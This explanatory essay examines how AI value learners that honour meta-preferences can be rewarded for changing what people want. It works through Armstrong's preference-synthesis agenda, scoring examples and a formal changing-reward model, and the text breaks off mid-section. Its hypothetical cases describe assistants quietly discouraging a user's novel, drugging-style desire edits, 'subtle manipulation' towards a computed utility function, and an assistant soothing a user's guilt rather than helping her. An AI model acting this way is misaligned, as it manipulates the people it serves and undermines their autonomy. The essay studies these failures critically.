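# AI systems that change people's desires to satisfy their meta-preferences

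## Preferences about preferences, and why a value learner needs them

People have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. For example, a smoker can crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away. Many researchers hope to build AI systems that work out what people want and help them get it. If such a system ignored the smoker's wish, it would keep supplying cigarettes. But a system that takes meta-preferences into account can satisfy them by changing the person's desires, and it may change them in a way the person didn't intend.

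An object-level preference is a preference about anything other than one's own preferences, such as wanting a cigarette or a window seat. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. A preference-change preference is a meta-preference about the process that forms or alters one's preferences. The smoker might gladly lose her craving through patches and counselling, but be furious to learn that her husband had been drugging her coffee to remove it.

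The term "preference-change preference" comes from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses "preference" broadly to mean any mental process, reflective or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking for something, so cravings and considered judgements both count.

### Frankfurt's second-order desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the underlying idea in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". In his terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. He thought that many animals have first-order desires but that only humans seem able to evaluate their own. A person often also wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

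Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe Frankfurt's example of two addicts who each want to take a drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does, while the wanton addict has no preference about which desire does. If both take the drug, an observer sees the same behaviour, but only the unwilling addict objects to what he did. A Pomona College course page on Frankfurt's essay explains that the unwilling addict's will is not free "because it is not the will that he ...".

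Most cases are milder than addiction. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to practise law, at least enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that desire and would like to be a painter.

Conflict of this kind is unpleasant in itself. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) argued that our habit of approving and disapproving of our own feelings divides us, and that this division "impairs our capacity for untroubled spontaneity". So a person can have a meta-preference for the conflict to stop without favouring either side, which is an awkward goal to give an AI system.

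### Guilty pleasures and unwanted dislikes

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) sorts the combinations into a four-way table. The paper is about recommender systems, which pick what a user sees next on a platform, but the table applies to any preference. The film and exercise examples below come from the paper.

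| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having that preference** | Righteous pleasure: loving one's work and being glad of it | Righteous hatred: an ex-smoker who finds smoke disgusting and is pleased about it |
| **Dislikes having that preference** | Guilty pleasure: enjoying a film and wishing one did not | Guilty hatred: disliking exercise and disliking that about oneself |

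Ashton and Franklin give a reason why a machine shouldn't simply leave the top row alone and fix the bottom row. Disliking a preference one has now is different from wanting to be rid of it in future. Someone who is a little ashamed of their taste in films, for example, may not want to lose it. Ashton and Franklin call a preference about one's future preferences a "conative preference". One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he is missing out on a whole cuisine. Franklin and colleagues count such wishes as meta-preferences too, and the term has that wider sense here. The distinction still matters because a system can fail a person in two ways. It can change her preferences in ways she does not want, or it can keep satisfying her present tastes and so keep her in a state she wants to leave.

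*Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a short talk by Steiner, lists three things that "she wants to quit smoking" might mean. The smoker might accept a pill that stopped her smoking. She might have certain feelings about smoking and talk about it in certain ways. Or, given the chance to edit the code of a very powerful AI, she might make sure that it did not count smoking among her real preferences. Steiner thinks these share a pattern but no common essence. One can be true of a person without the others. For example, not everyone who talks every day about quitting would take the pill.

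### Why behaviour is not enough

Value learning means having an AI infer what people want from evidence and then act on the result. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes someone's choices and infers the goals that would make those choices sensible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a system's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, find that these methods share the assumption that a single objective can represent a person's preferences, with an authority that stays fixed over time.

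People with conflicting desires do not fit that assumption. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. Their mathematical model of an online platform has the same structure. The platform is designed only to serve its users' welfare, but because it observes only their behaviour, it can still increase usage while making them worse off. To define "worse off", Kleinberg and colleagues split each user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and count the forward-looking self's preferences as the real ones. That choice seems sensible, but the modellers had to make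 it themselves because behaviour alone doesn't show which self's preferences should count.

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point in the 1970s, as Brown recounts. Someone watching a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a deserved reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown's modern example is a user who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds, for which Brown offers six explanations. The user may like such videos and want more of them. The video may have only caught the user's eye, in which case the user might be indifferent between the two kinds, prefer the kind they skipped, or think both a waste of time and want something else. The user may have hated every second. Or the user may not have been watching at all, because their spouse had started talking.

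When asked directly, young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished the content that draws engagement from the content they thought an ideal feed should put first.

Behaviour carries some information about meta-preferences, because people sometimes restrict their own future choices. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let participants set screen-time limits on their phones that they could not easily override. No one paid them to use the limits, but 78 percent set binding ones and kept them through the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. This is hard to explain unless many people disapprove of part of their own desire to use their phones. We can't tell from the limits whether they wanted to lose that desire or only to restrain it.

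Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper by Franklin and colleagues, gave a general version of the argument in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. He criticised cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which the AI assumes that the human knows the true goal and is trying to achieve it. But people procrastinate and hold prejudices they would rather not hold. When their actions contradict their words, the design gives the AI no reason to favour one over the other, so it could reasonably treat either as showing their true goal. Addiction is worse. An addict may both choose and ask to continue, even though she would have asked never to start if she had never started.

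Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rational she is without assumptions about what counts as rational. A guest who loves chips and acts sensibly eats the same number as a guest who wants none and has no self-control, so more data of the same kind will not help tell them apart.

Armstrong proposed having the AI model meta-preferences explicitly, so that an influence on someone's choices counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, regards it as one. Armstrong later developed this into a procedure for synthesising a person's preferences. Franklin and colleagues warn, however, that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong object-level preference. A faint regret about liking cake, for example, seems a poor reason to take away someone's taste for it.

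### Mira and her assistant

Suppose Mira wants to write a novel, but she also wants to spend her evenings, her only free time, watching television. She wants these desires to stop conflicting, because she feels guilty when she watches television and resentful when she writes. Her desires to write and to watch television are object-level preferences, and her desire for them to stop conflicting is a meta-preference. Her AI assistant has correctly learned all three preferences and tries to satisfy them all.

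The assistant can help Mira write, perhaps by finding her a free hour before work and breaking the book into scenes short enough to finish in that time, so that writing no longer competes with television after dinner. Or it can make her stop caring about writing. It could mention now and then how few first novels find a publisher, let the subject drop when she brings it up, and always have another good series ready, so that by spring she no longer thinks about the book. Both approaches end the conflict, and Mira's wish, as she expressed it, is compatible with either.

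An AI that honours a person's meta-preferences can satisfy them by changing what she wants. If changing a desire is easier than serving it, the AI may score higher on its objective by removing the desire, even if she would have wanted to keep it. Here, "desire editing" means changing what a person wants, by any means from persuasion to drugs, so that an objective scores higher.

Kanwal and Tran's own proposal shows how easy this mistake is to make. They list "inner coherence", meaning little conflict among a person's layers of preference, as a meta-preference that should constrain an AI. Their example is someone who seeks a higher income to support a family and finds that the longer hours harm the family. Restoring coherence there may mean revising the income goal, which seems right because the income was only ever a means. But the proposed measure of conflict tracks only how far the layers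 disagree, so it would fall just as much if the parent stopped caring about the family. Kanwal and Tran add separate limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, and those limits have to prevent this outcome because the coherence measure can't.

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, gives a reason to be cautious about saying that the assistant removed the wrong desire because the real Mira is the writer. When a heroin addict wishes she did not crave heroin, most people judge that the craving is not part of her true self. In Knobe's reversed case, a woman feels an aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it to fit in with her friends. People then tend to see her true self in the aversion, even though she rejects it. When a student is torn between two subjects, neither better than the other, most people side with the one she is drawn to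 over the one she thinks she ought to study. Knobe concludes that people see whatever they consider good in a person as her true self.

This is evidence about how onlookers judge, not about whose wishes a machine should follow. It is still a useful warning for designers, because they probably think more highly of novels than of television. Mira may decide, like Brown's lawyer, that the ambition was always somebody else's, and be glad to lose it.

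### Three cases to keep apart

Mira may get the change she asked for and still object to how it came about. Suppose she tells the assistant that she would like to want less television, and it quietly recommends dull programmes until she gives up television altogether. She would have rejected that method. Franklin and colleagues allow that a preference can satisfy all of someone's meta-preferences and still have been formed in the wrong way. They cite Colburn's argument that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because the person cannot correctly understand why she has the resulting preference.

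The case is different when Mira asks only for an end to the conflict, and the assistant removes whichever desire is easiest to remove. Armstrong described the general pattern in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. An AI told to maximise whatever goal a human agrees to does best if the human agrees to the goal that is easiest to score highly on. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same incentive in recommender systems, which can gain by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Television is easier to supply than a finished novel. If the television habit had been easier to remove, the assistant would have removed that instead, and Mira might have been delighted, but only by luck.

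The assistant can also leave both desires alone and change the meta-preference. It persuades Mira that all creative people live with inner conflict and that she should stop minding hers. She is still on the sofa and not writing, but she no longer has an unmet wish about her desires. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender that obeys its users' meta-preferences could aim to change those first, and so gain a kind of permission for everything else it does. They leave open how easy this would be, but they think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, while it may take something like a chronic illness to change that wish. But an AI that learns meta-preferences by asking about them also chooses the questions, and Armstrong points out that this choice can influence what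 people later endorse.

Steiner notes that a change in what someone wants will probably change her meta-preferences too, so removing a desire can change a meta-preference without anyone intending it. If Mira stops caring about her novel, she may in time stop wishing that she cared. If the assistant then asks whether she is content with the result, she can honestly say yes.

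## Two ways to build a meta-preference into an objective

Mira's assistant could satisfy her wish for less conflict by changing her desires, because fulfilling that wish was one of its goals. A designer could instead have used the wish as information about how much weight to give her other preferences. The risk of desire editing depends heavily on which of these uses the designer chooses.

A value learner needs an objective, which is a rule that scores each possible outcome. One way to build in a meta-preference is reweighting, where it only changes how many points another preference is worth. The other is a state goal, which awards points when the person's mind is in a certain state, such as not wanting cigarettes. Unlike reweighting, a state goal directly rewards the system for changing the person's mind.

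### The smoking calculation

Suppose a smoker's desire to smoke has a weight of 4, so an outcome in which she smokes scores 4 points. An outcome in which she doesn't smoke scores 3 because she also cares about her health. With only these scores in its objective, the system would help her smoke. But she also wishes she didn't want cigarettes. Reweighting uses that wish to lower the weight of smoking from 4 to 1. A state goal keeps the weight at 4 and adds 6 points to any outcome in which she doesn't want to smoke.

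| Outcome | No meta-preference | Reweighting | State goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| She craves cigarettes and smokes | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| She craves cigarettes and does not smoke | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| She has lost the craving and does not smoke | 3 | 3 | 9 |

With reweighting, the system helps her avoid smoking, because 3 is greater than 1, but it gains nothing more if she also loses the craving. It might still remove the craving if that were the easiest way to keep her from smoking, but a walk home that avoids the tobacconist would earn the same 3 points. With the state goal, losing the craving scores highest by a wide margin, and it earns 9 points whether she went to counselling or someone drugged her coffee. Even a much smaller bonus than 6 would have been enough, since anything above 1 would have made removing the craving score higher than letting her smoke.

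More oddly, the state goal gives its highest score to an outcome she never asked for. If she lost the craving but kept smoking out of habit, the outcome would earn both the 4 and the 6, for a total of 10.

Reweighting has this advantage only if the system can't alter the weights by altering her. If it recalculated them every morning from what she wanted that day, it could raise its score by giving her desires that are easy to satisfy. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong considered defining a person's preferences counterfactually, roughly as what the person would have wanted without the AI's interference, but he didn't think it was clear how to do that.

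### Armstrong's agenda

In June 2019 Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a research agenda that relies mainly on reweighting. He wanted an AI to take one person at one moment and build her a utility function, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. He doesn't think people already have utility functions. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he explained that he wanted to build one because other kinds of preferences tend to change with the order in which people encounter their options.

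He aimed for a result that was adequate rather than elegant. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, a 2018 forerunner of the agenda, he explained that an adequate result should not be disastrous by the person's current values, and that a strong value or meta-value should have a strong influence unless her other values firmly oppose it.

The building blocks are **partial preferences**, comparisons that people make inside small mental models by varying one thing and ignoring the rest. For example, someone going to the cinema would rather take a friend than go alone, and almost nothing else affects that judgement. Each partial preference has a weight, which is its intensity relative to the others. Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because he and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal them. What people say can mislead too, but when they knowingly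 lie, their mental models differ from their words. He admits that defining preferences this way is an assumption he chose and that nothing in the world requires it.

**One-step hypotheticals.** At any moment people are thinking about very few of their preferences, so the AI has to estimate what they would think if something prompted them. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong defines the prompt as a short intervention, such as an email or a friend's question, that makes the person consider a situation and judge it, whether or not she answers. The prompt must also be the first she receives in some period, perhaps a week, so that earlier prompts have not shifted her views. It can raise something new to her, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, but it can't take her through a long argument.

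Armstrong is this careful because questions can create preferences as well as reveal them. A questioner trying to maximise the same utility function it is working out has a motive to ask leading questions. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) described this motive, and the agenda relies on separate work on learning processes that the AI cannot influence. A related loophole is the meta-preference "if I hear a convincing argument that something is good, I want to prefer it". An AI could use this to justify any amount of persuasion, so Armstrong accepts such conditional wishes only when the condition would be met by a little information that is unlikely to manipulate the person.

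A person's answers to hypothetical questions will often contradict each other. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. The hypothetical answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions that the violin is handmade. To settle on a price, the AI might ask whether the person's morning or evening self represents them better, and whether they really care about handmade things or just like the sound of the word. Their meta-preferences bear on both questions. This is the most harmless form of reweighting, since the AI can favour the morning answers without changing the person.

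In practice, Armstrong thinks, an AI could ask one or two real questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted any further answers. A commenter asked why the later answers should be the tainted ones, since we usually trust opinions more after people have thought about them. The challenge seems fair, because thinking something over can reveal what a person wants or change it, and the rule about first reactions treats both as contamination.

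**Adding up the weights.** The AI then groups similar partial preferences, extends them to situations the person has not considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them together. Armstrong expects most conflicts to end in compromise. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games. He thinks identity preferences, which concern the sort of person one is, are more fragile. Instead of adding these, he suggests a formula whose result stays close to the lowest score among them, so that the AI cannot easily make up for ruining one part of a person's identity by improving another.

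### How the meta-preferences enter

By default, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences beneath them. The 2018 post gives a possible calculation, in which every value has a weight and an endorsement of other values or goals, from −1 (full disapproval) to 1 (full approval). The AI multiplies each weight by the matching endorsement and adds the results. If the smoker's wish to smoke has weight 4 and she disapproves of it with weight 3, the sum is 4 − 3 = 1, the reweighted figure in the table.

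The total can't fall below zero. If she disapproved with weight 10, the sum would be −6 and the AI would set it to 0. Armstrong's reason is that disowning a desire differs from having the opposite desire. In a reply to a commenter, he distinguished wanting to be thin, wanting to be fat, and not wanting to care about one's weight. Someone who doesn't want to care about her weight doesn't necessarily want to be fat. Similarly, a smoker who disowns her craving gives the AI less reason to bring her cigarettes, but only her concern for her health gives it a reason to take them away.

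Armstrong was less careful about weights in his earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*. There the AI uses a person's meta-preferences to correct the preferences her behaviour reveals. She might want her choices to be free of an influence, such as prejudice or worry, or to have a property they lack, such as consistency over time. Higher levels always override lower ones, and Armstrong accepted that this creates a need for still higher levels. For example, someone might want her choices not to depend on options she doesn't take, yet choose the second-largest slice of cake so as not to look greedy. That choice depends on the largest slice being there, so she needs a third-level preference to stop her meta-preference from overriding it.

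By 2019 he had dropped the automatic override. He wrote that a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. This partly addresses Franklin and colleagues' worry about faint regrets.

The agenda also puts meta-preferences in an order, and each can refer only to those below it. Otherwise, a meta-preference could change its own weight. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so it could increase its own weight, while "I want complexity in my values" is also simple and could reduce its own weight. In the 2018 post, the AI instead lines up the values in every possible order, lets each one adjust only those after it, and averages the results. Armstrong still regards preferences about their own weight as an unsolved problem.

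Some meta-preferences are about how a person's preferences should be combined into a utility function. Philosophers, for example, might want their higher-order preferences to count for more. Armstrong lets such wishes shape the process but not dictate the final form of the utility function. He would accept a wish to give simple preferences extra weight, but not a wish that the utility function be simple.

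This is close to the difference between reweighting and a state goal. If a simple result were itself a target, the AI could reach it by discarding preferences. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong made a similar complaint about reflective equilibrium, the condition in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences all agree. He pointed out that completely flat preferences reach it very easily. Someone who stops caring about almost everything has no inner conflict, but she has also lost most of what she valued.

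### Goals about the person's own mind

Armstrong's agenda includes state goals as well as reweighting. His utility function scores states of the person as well as states of the world, because people care about being satisfied with life or being an honourable friend. He notes that people often phrase meta-preferences as wishes about who they are, such as "I want to be more generous". An AI could respond to that wish by giving more weight to the person's generous impulses, for example by reminding her of a friend's birthday or helping her set up a donation. It could also treat the wish as a goal about her character and score higher by making her more generous.

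Her words are compatible with both. Steiner's smokers show the same ambiguity. A smoker who would take a pill to stop smoking is asking for a change in herself, and one who would edit the AI's code so that smoking doesn't count is asking for reweighting.

A designer who avoids state goals out of caution is left with pure reweighting, which doesn't reward helping people change their desires. In the smoking table, a woman who fights her craving every day for life scores 3, the same as if she were free of it. The system has no reason to tell her about nicotine patches unless they also help her avoid smoking. Ashton and Franklin's mushroom-hater fares even worse. He has no liking for mushrooms to strengthen, and if an AI gave "eats mushrooms" more points, he would just get food he dislikes. He needs his taste to change, and a system has a reason to help with that only if its objective rewards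 the change.

Armstrong saw that apparently reasonable goals of this kind can reward manipulation. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, the AI uses forecasts of how much weight a person will come to give each value. Suppose it expects the weight on one value to end up at either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and so uses 5. Whichever happens, the AI's goal won't match what the person wants. The person would then naturally want to agree with the values the AI has computed. Armstrong concedes that this wish would motivate the AI to manipulate the person until their weights were the "right" ones, and that the person might find this dubious.

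The forecasts have another weakness, which affects reweighting even without a state goal. Armstrong gives the example of a person who has never thought about liposuction. They would turn against it if it were first described as a cheat for lazy people, but favour it if it were first described as a way for efficient people to optimise, so an AI that chose the description would also choose the weight. Armstrong therefore counted only futures in which the person's values develop "naturally", without undue rigging by the AI. He said that defining those futures exactly was vitally important and that he had yet to do it. The 2019 agenda partly avoids the problem by using the person's preferences at about the present moment. Armstrong notes that a short period captures passing urges, while a longer one leaves more room for manipulation.

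A weight also doesn't record where a desire came from. In the interview, Armstrong imagined that someone had bred a race of slaves who did not particularly enjoy being slaves but wanted it very strongly. Most of us would hesitate to count their wish in full, although it may be as strong as any of ours. He used the case to show how our concepts fail in unfamiliar situations, since slavery as we know it almost always involves coercion. He considered such failures the hardest part of the agenda, harder than contradiction or manipulation. By the time of another podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he was working on how to extend goals when the concepts behind them break down.

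### When the person disagrees with the result

Even if the synthesis works, Armstrong expects a person to reject what the AI tells her she really prefers. People tend to reject values simply because others impose them, and he thinks almost everyone has a weak preference for doing so. In 2018 he wasn't sure this mattered much. If people would object equally to any answer, the AI might as well ignore the objection, and if they would object to some answers more than others, it could try to keep the objection small. By 2019 he was more worried, and thought people might object to how the AI imposed the result rather than to the result itself.

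An AI could remove the disagreement by changing the person who disagrees. Armstrong expects people's other preferences to prevent it from forcibly rewriting their minds, because in his general approach to disasters, a strong enough preference against an outcome pushes the synthesis away from it. But this protection is then one more term in the sum, and other terms can outweigh it. If the smoker's objection to secret drugging had weight 4, drugging her would score 9 − 4 = 5, which still beats letting her smoke or leaving her with the craving. Successful counselling would score the full 9, so the system would choose counselling if it could rely on it to work. To rule out drugging when counselling fails, her objection would need a weight above 5. People probably do feel very strongly about having their minds rewritten, so Armstrong may well be right about the extreme case. But people object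 less to milder methods, and the smoker may not object at the time to a method she never notices.

Armstrong was less strict about milder methods. He proposed involving the person in the synthesis so that she would be more inclined to accept it. The AI could draft her utility function and refine it with her. He also suggested that if we were confident the function was fairly safe, we might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" her preferences towards it.

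A commenter asked why anyone would want that. Armstrong answered that our preferences are inconsistent, so a person told what she truly prefers would probably insist on something subtly different. The commenter replied that the AI could let her insist, and let her change the function if she thought she wanted to. Over time she might learn that being capricious with her AI did not serve her well, but if she discovered the manipulation, she might rebel more and trust the AI less.

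The commenter has the stronger argument. If she objects to how the result was brought about, secretly nudging her towards it gives her another reason to object. The suggestion also assumes that the AI's account of her preferences is more accurate than her complaint about it, but her complaint is one of the few ways anyone would find out that the AI was wrong. A more recent post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviews attempts to separate good counsel from manipulation and finds no principled line between them. A designer who permitted only "subtle" manipulation would therefore have trouble saying how much manipulation was allowed.

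### Steiner's criticism

Charlie Steiner liked Armstrong's outline more than most proposals for value learning, but he thought it had too many hand-designed parts. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he compared it to early image recognition. Researchers spent years designing features that made sense to humans, but large models with a lot of computing power and almost no hand-designed features later did much better. He suspected that a large model might also solve some of Armstrong's problems if researchers left out some of the detail.

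He was also wary of relying on meta-preferences. People often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, and if he didn't trust an AI, further steps of such reasoning would make him trust it less. Steiner accepted that Armstrong's scheme needs these steps. He thought this was because the AI collects many separate judgements without building an explicit model of the whole person that could keep her preferences consistent, so it has to use her meta-preferences to combine them.

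This is a serious objection to the weights. The calculation that cut smoking from 4 to 1 works only if the 3 is right, and people may be bad at judging their own desires. But a large learned model would still involve a choice between reweighting and state goals, made inside the model where a designer would find it harder to check. Somebody also has to decide how the process starts. A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts, *A theory of human values*, argued that at some point people must hand control to a framework or a procedure for reflection that they specified in advance.

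A deeper doubt is whether meta-preferences exist at all. In his later talk, Steiner treated all preferences as patterns that we use to predict and talk about people. Someone commenting on Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals similarly said that nothing in the mind actually is a preference. Armstrong could accept much of this. For this sort of reason, he spoke of synthesising a utility function rather than discovering one. On this view, the AI has no hidden true answer to check its work against, so the designer partly decides whether "she wants to quit" becomes a weight or a goal.

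Steiner also asked where a person would end up if a system kept acting on her wishes to change, since each change may alter the next wish. He compared the process to water running downhill. The water might settle in a nearby lake, meaning someone recognisably like her with somewhat updated and perhaps more consistent preferences. Or it might run to the ocean, meaning the same dull state for everyone, with little trace of where they began. He was unsure about the comparison because people can also change in sudden jumps, so even a short route could take them far from where they started.

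If meta-preferences are patterns, a state goal has a practical problem as well. The system needs some sign that the smoker no longer wants to smoke before it can award the 6 points, and that sign will be a pattern in what she does or says. If it judges by what she says, it could earn the points by making the subject so tiresome that she stops mentioning cigarettes, even if she still craves and smokes them.

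## When changing a desire scores higher than serving it

If Mira's assistant treats the end of her inner conflict as a state goal, it earns the same points for that goal whether she writes the novel or stops caring about it. Its choice between the two then depends on how likely each is to work, how much effort each takes, and what else its objective includes.

### Mira's numbers

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the objective awards 10 points if Mira's conflict is over by the end of the year, and the assistant has to pick one approach and stick to it. Helping her write works 40 percent of the time, because novels are hard to finish and Mira is tired. The objective also deducts 3 points for the effort of planning, reading drafts and encouraging her, so the expected score is 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1. Dulling her wish to write works 95 percent of the time, and the deduction is only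 0.5 points because it takes little more than a few discouraging remarks, so the expected score is 0.95 × 10 − 0.5 = 9.

This objective gives no points for the novel itself, which Mira wants for its own sake. Adding 12 points if she writes it raises the score for helping to 0.4 × (10 + 12) − 3 = 5.8, but editing still scores 9. The assistant scores higher by making her stop wanting to write, even though it has correctly learned that the novel matters more to her than an end to the conflict.

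Mira would presumably object to that, and the objective can account for this by subtracting w points if the assistant changes her desires unasked. Editing then scores 9 − w, so helping scores higher only if w is more than 3.2. This assumes the penalty applies to every attempt. If it applies only when Mira notices, and she notices half the time, w has to be more than 6.4.

Even then, the assistant leaves her ambition alone only because it has to stick to one approach. If it could help first and switch to editing when that failed, it would then choose between editing, worth 9 − w, and giving up, worth 0. Mira's objection would need a weight above 9 to prevent the edit. With a weight of 5, the assistant would spend months helping her write and then, in the 60 percent of cases where she got stuck, talk her out of the book.

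Changing the other numbers can also make helping score higher, even if Mira doesn't object. Each row below changes one number and goes back to a single choice of approach.

| Change | Helping | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 9 |
| Helping costs nothing | 8.8 | 9 |
| Helping works 55 percent of the time | 9.1 | 9 |
| The novel is worth 21 points | 9.4 | 9 |
| Editing costs 4 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Editing works 60 percent of the time | 5.8 | 5.5 |

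Making help free is not quite enough to stop the system from changing Mira's ambition. Making the system a moderately better writing coach would be enough, but a good coach knows what encourages her and what puts her off, and it can use that knowledge just as well to discourage her.

The result also depends on how the objective treats an unfulfilled wish. So far, Mira has gained 12 points for a finished novel and lost nothing for an unfinished one. Suppose she instead loses 12 points if the novel doesn't get written. If that loss counts whatever she later wants, helping scores −6.2 and editing scores −3, so the gap is still 3.2. If the loss counts only while she still wants to write, editing removes the loss along with the wish, so its score rises to 8.4 and the gap grows to 14.6. Counting a disappointment only while someone feels it, though it sounds reasonable, greatly increases the reward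 for removing the wish.

### The general condition

Editing scores higher than serving when its expected benefit, minus its cost and the weight of the person's objection, is greater than the expected benefit of serving minus the cost of serving:

pₑVₑ − cₑ − w > pₛVₛ − cₛ

Here p is the chance that an approach works, V is its value under the objective if it works, and c is the resources it takes. The subscripts e and s stand for editing and serving. Vₛ is usually larger than Vₑ, because serving fulfils the desire as well as the meta-preference. Editing scores higher if it is so much more reliable, or takes so many fewer resources, that it makes up the difference. Under pure reweighting, Vₑ is usually small, so editing rarely scores higher.

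**Weak or vague desires are easier to change.** Kanwal and Tran review psychological research showing that after people choose between two options, they often like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens most often when their preferences were weak or uncertain. If Mira has only a vague idea for a book, a few evenings of picking television may start to weaken her wish to write, and the assistant only has to arrange for her to face that choice when she is tired. People also tend to keep a goal while changing how they pursue it. If Mira wants to write mainly to be creative, the assistant could offer her an easier hobby.

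A persuasive system has a higher pₑ. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong supposed that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda could give a person almost any set of values. An assistant on Mira's phone has much milder methods, but it acts almost entirely through what she reads and hears, so her opinion of the novel is one of the few things it can affect directly. Editing may also make her easier to serve afterwards. Ashton and Franklin repeat the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a recommender system can predict its users better by making them more predictable.

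The harder a desire is to satisfy, the more the inequality favours removing it. The assistant could write a novel in minutes, but Mira wants to write one herself, and the assistant can't give her more talent or a shorter working day. Sometimes a person does want such a desire removed. A woman in love with a man who will never love her back may be very glad of help in getting over him. The inequality has the same form in her case as in Mira's, and only the term w could distinguish them.

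Strong desires take more work to remove, and so do desires in which people have invested. Kanwal and Tran cite research on sunk costs, which finds that people are more likely to persist with a failing plan if they have already put a lot into it. Mira's ambition would therefore be harder to remove if she had finished two hundred pages than if she had only an idea for a plot. Friends who kept asking about the book would also make it harder, because the assistant would have to overcome their influence. Changing her desire also scores lower if she might discover the editing and stop using the assistant, provided the assistant plans far enough ahead to take that risk into account.

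Which desire gets removed can also depend on details of the scoring that look meaningless. Suppose a designer adds 100 points to every outcome in which Mira prefers television to writing. The bonus makes no difference to the assistant's choices unless it can affect what she prefers, in which case it has a strong reason to make her prefer television. Armstrong hoped to use this as a warning sign. If two objectives that should be equivalent lead to people with different values, the system is probably steering those values. But he saw that the test fails when the system turns the person into a yes-man. A yes-man agrees to whatever the system suggests, which suits almost any objective, so adjusting the scoring barely changes the outcome.

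### A formal model of changing preferences

Mira's assistant made one choice, but a real assistant acts many times, and each action can change how the person would rate the next one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation, extending the group's earlier analysis of recommender systems to AI alignment in general. In its first example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly, but she feels no guilt and is truly satisfied.

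The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. The world is in some state, and the system takes an action that earns a reward and leads, with certain probabilities, to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward under a reward function that never changes.

In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which the system's actions can change.

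| Part | Meaning | In Mira's case |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Pages written, free hours, what is on television |
| Θ | The possible cognitive states θ | How much she wants to write, to watch television and to stop feeling torn |
| A | The actions open to the system | What the assistant says, schedules and recommends |
| T | The probability of each next state and next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the action | A free hour may lead to new pages, and a remark about publishers may weaken her wish |
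| R_θ(s, a, s′) | The reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, as a person in cognitive state θ would rate it | How much a Mira who wants to write likes an evening of television, and how much a Mira who doesn't likes the same evening |

Carroll and colleagues define a cognitive state as anything that affects how a person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions. The definition is broad because current methods for learning rewards mix these influences together. They define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce if run on the person in that state.

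Since the same evening can have two ratings, the designer has to decide which rating to use. One option is **real-time reward**, which rates every step by the person's cognitive state at that step and adds up the results:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

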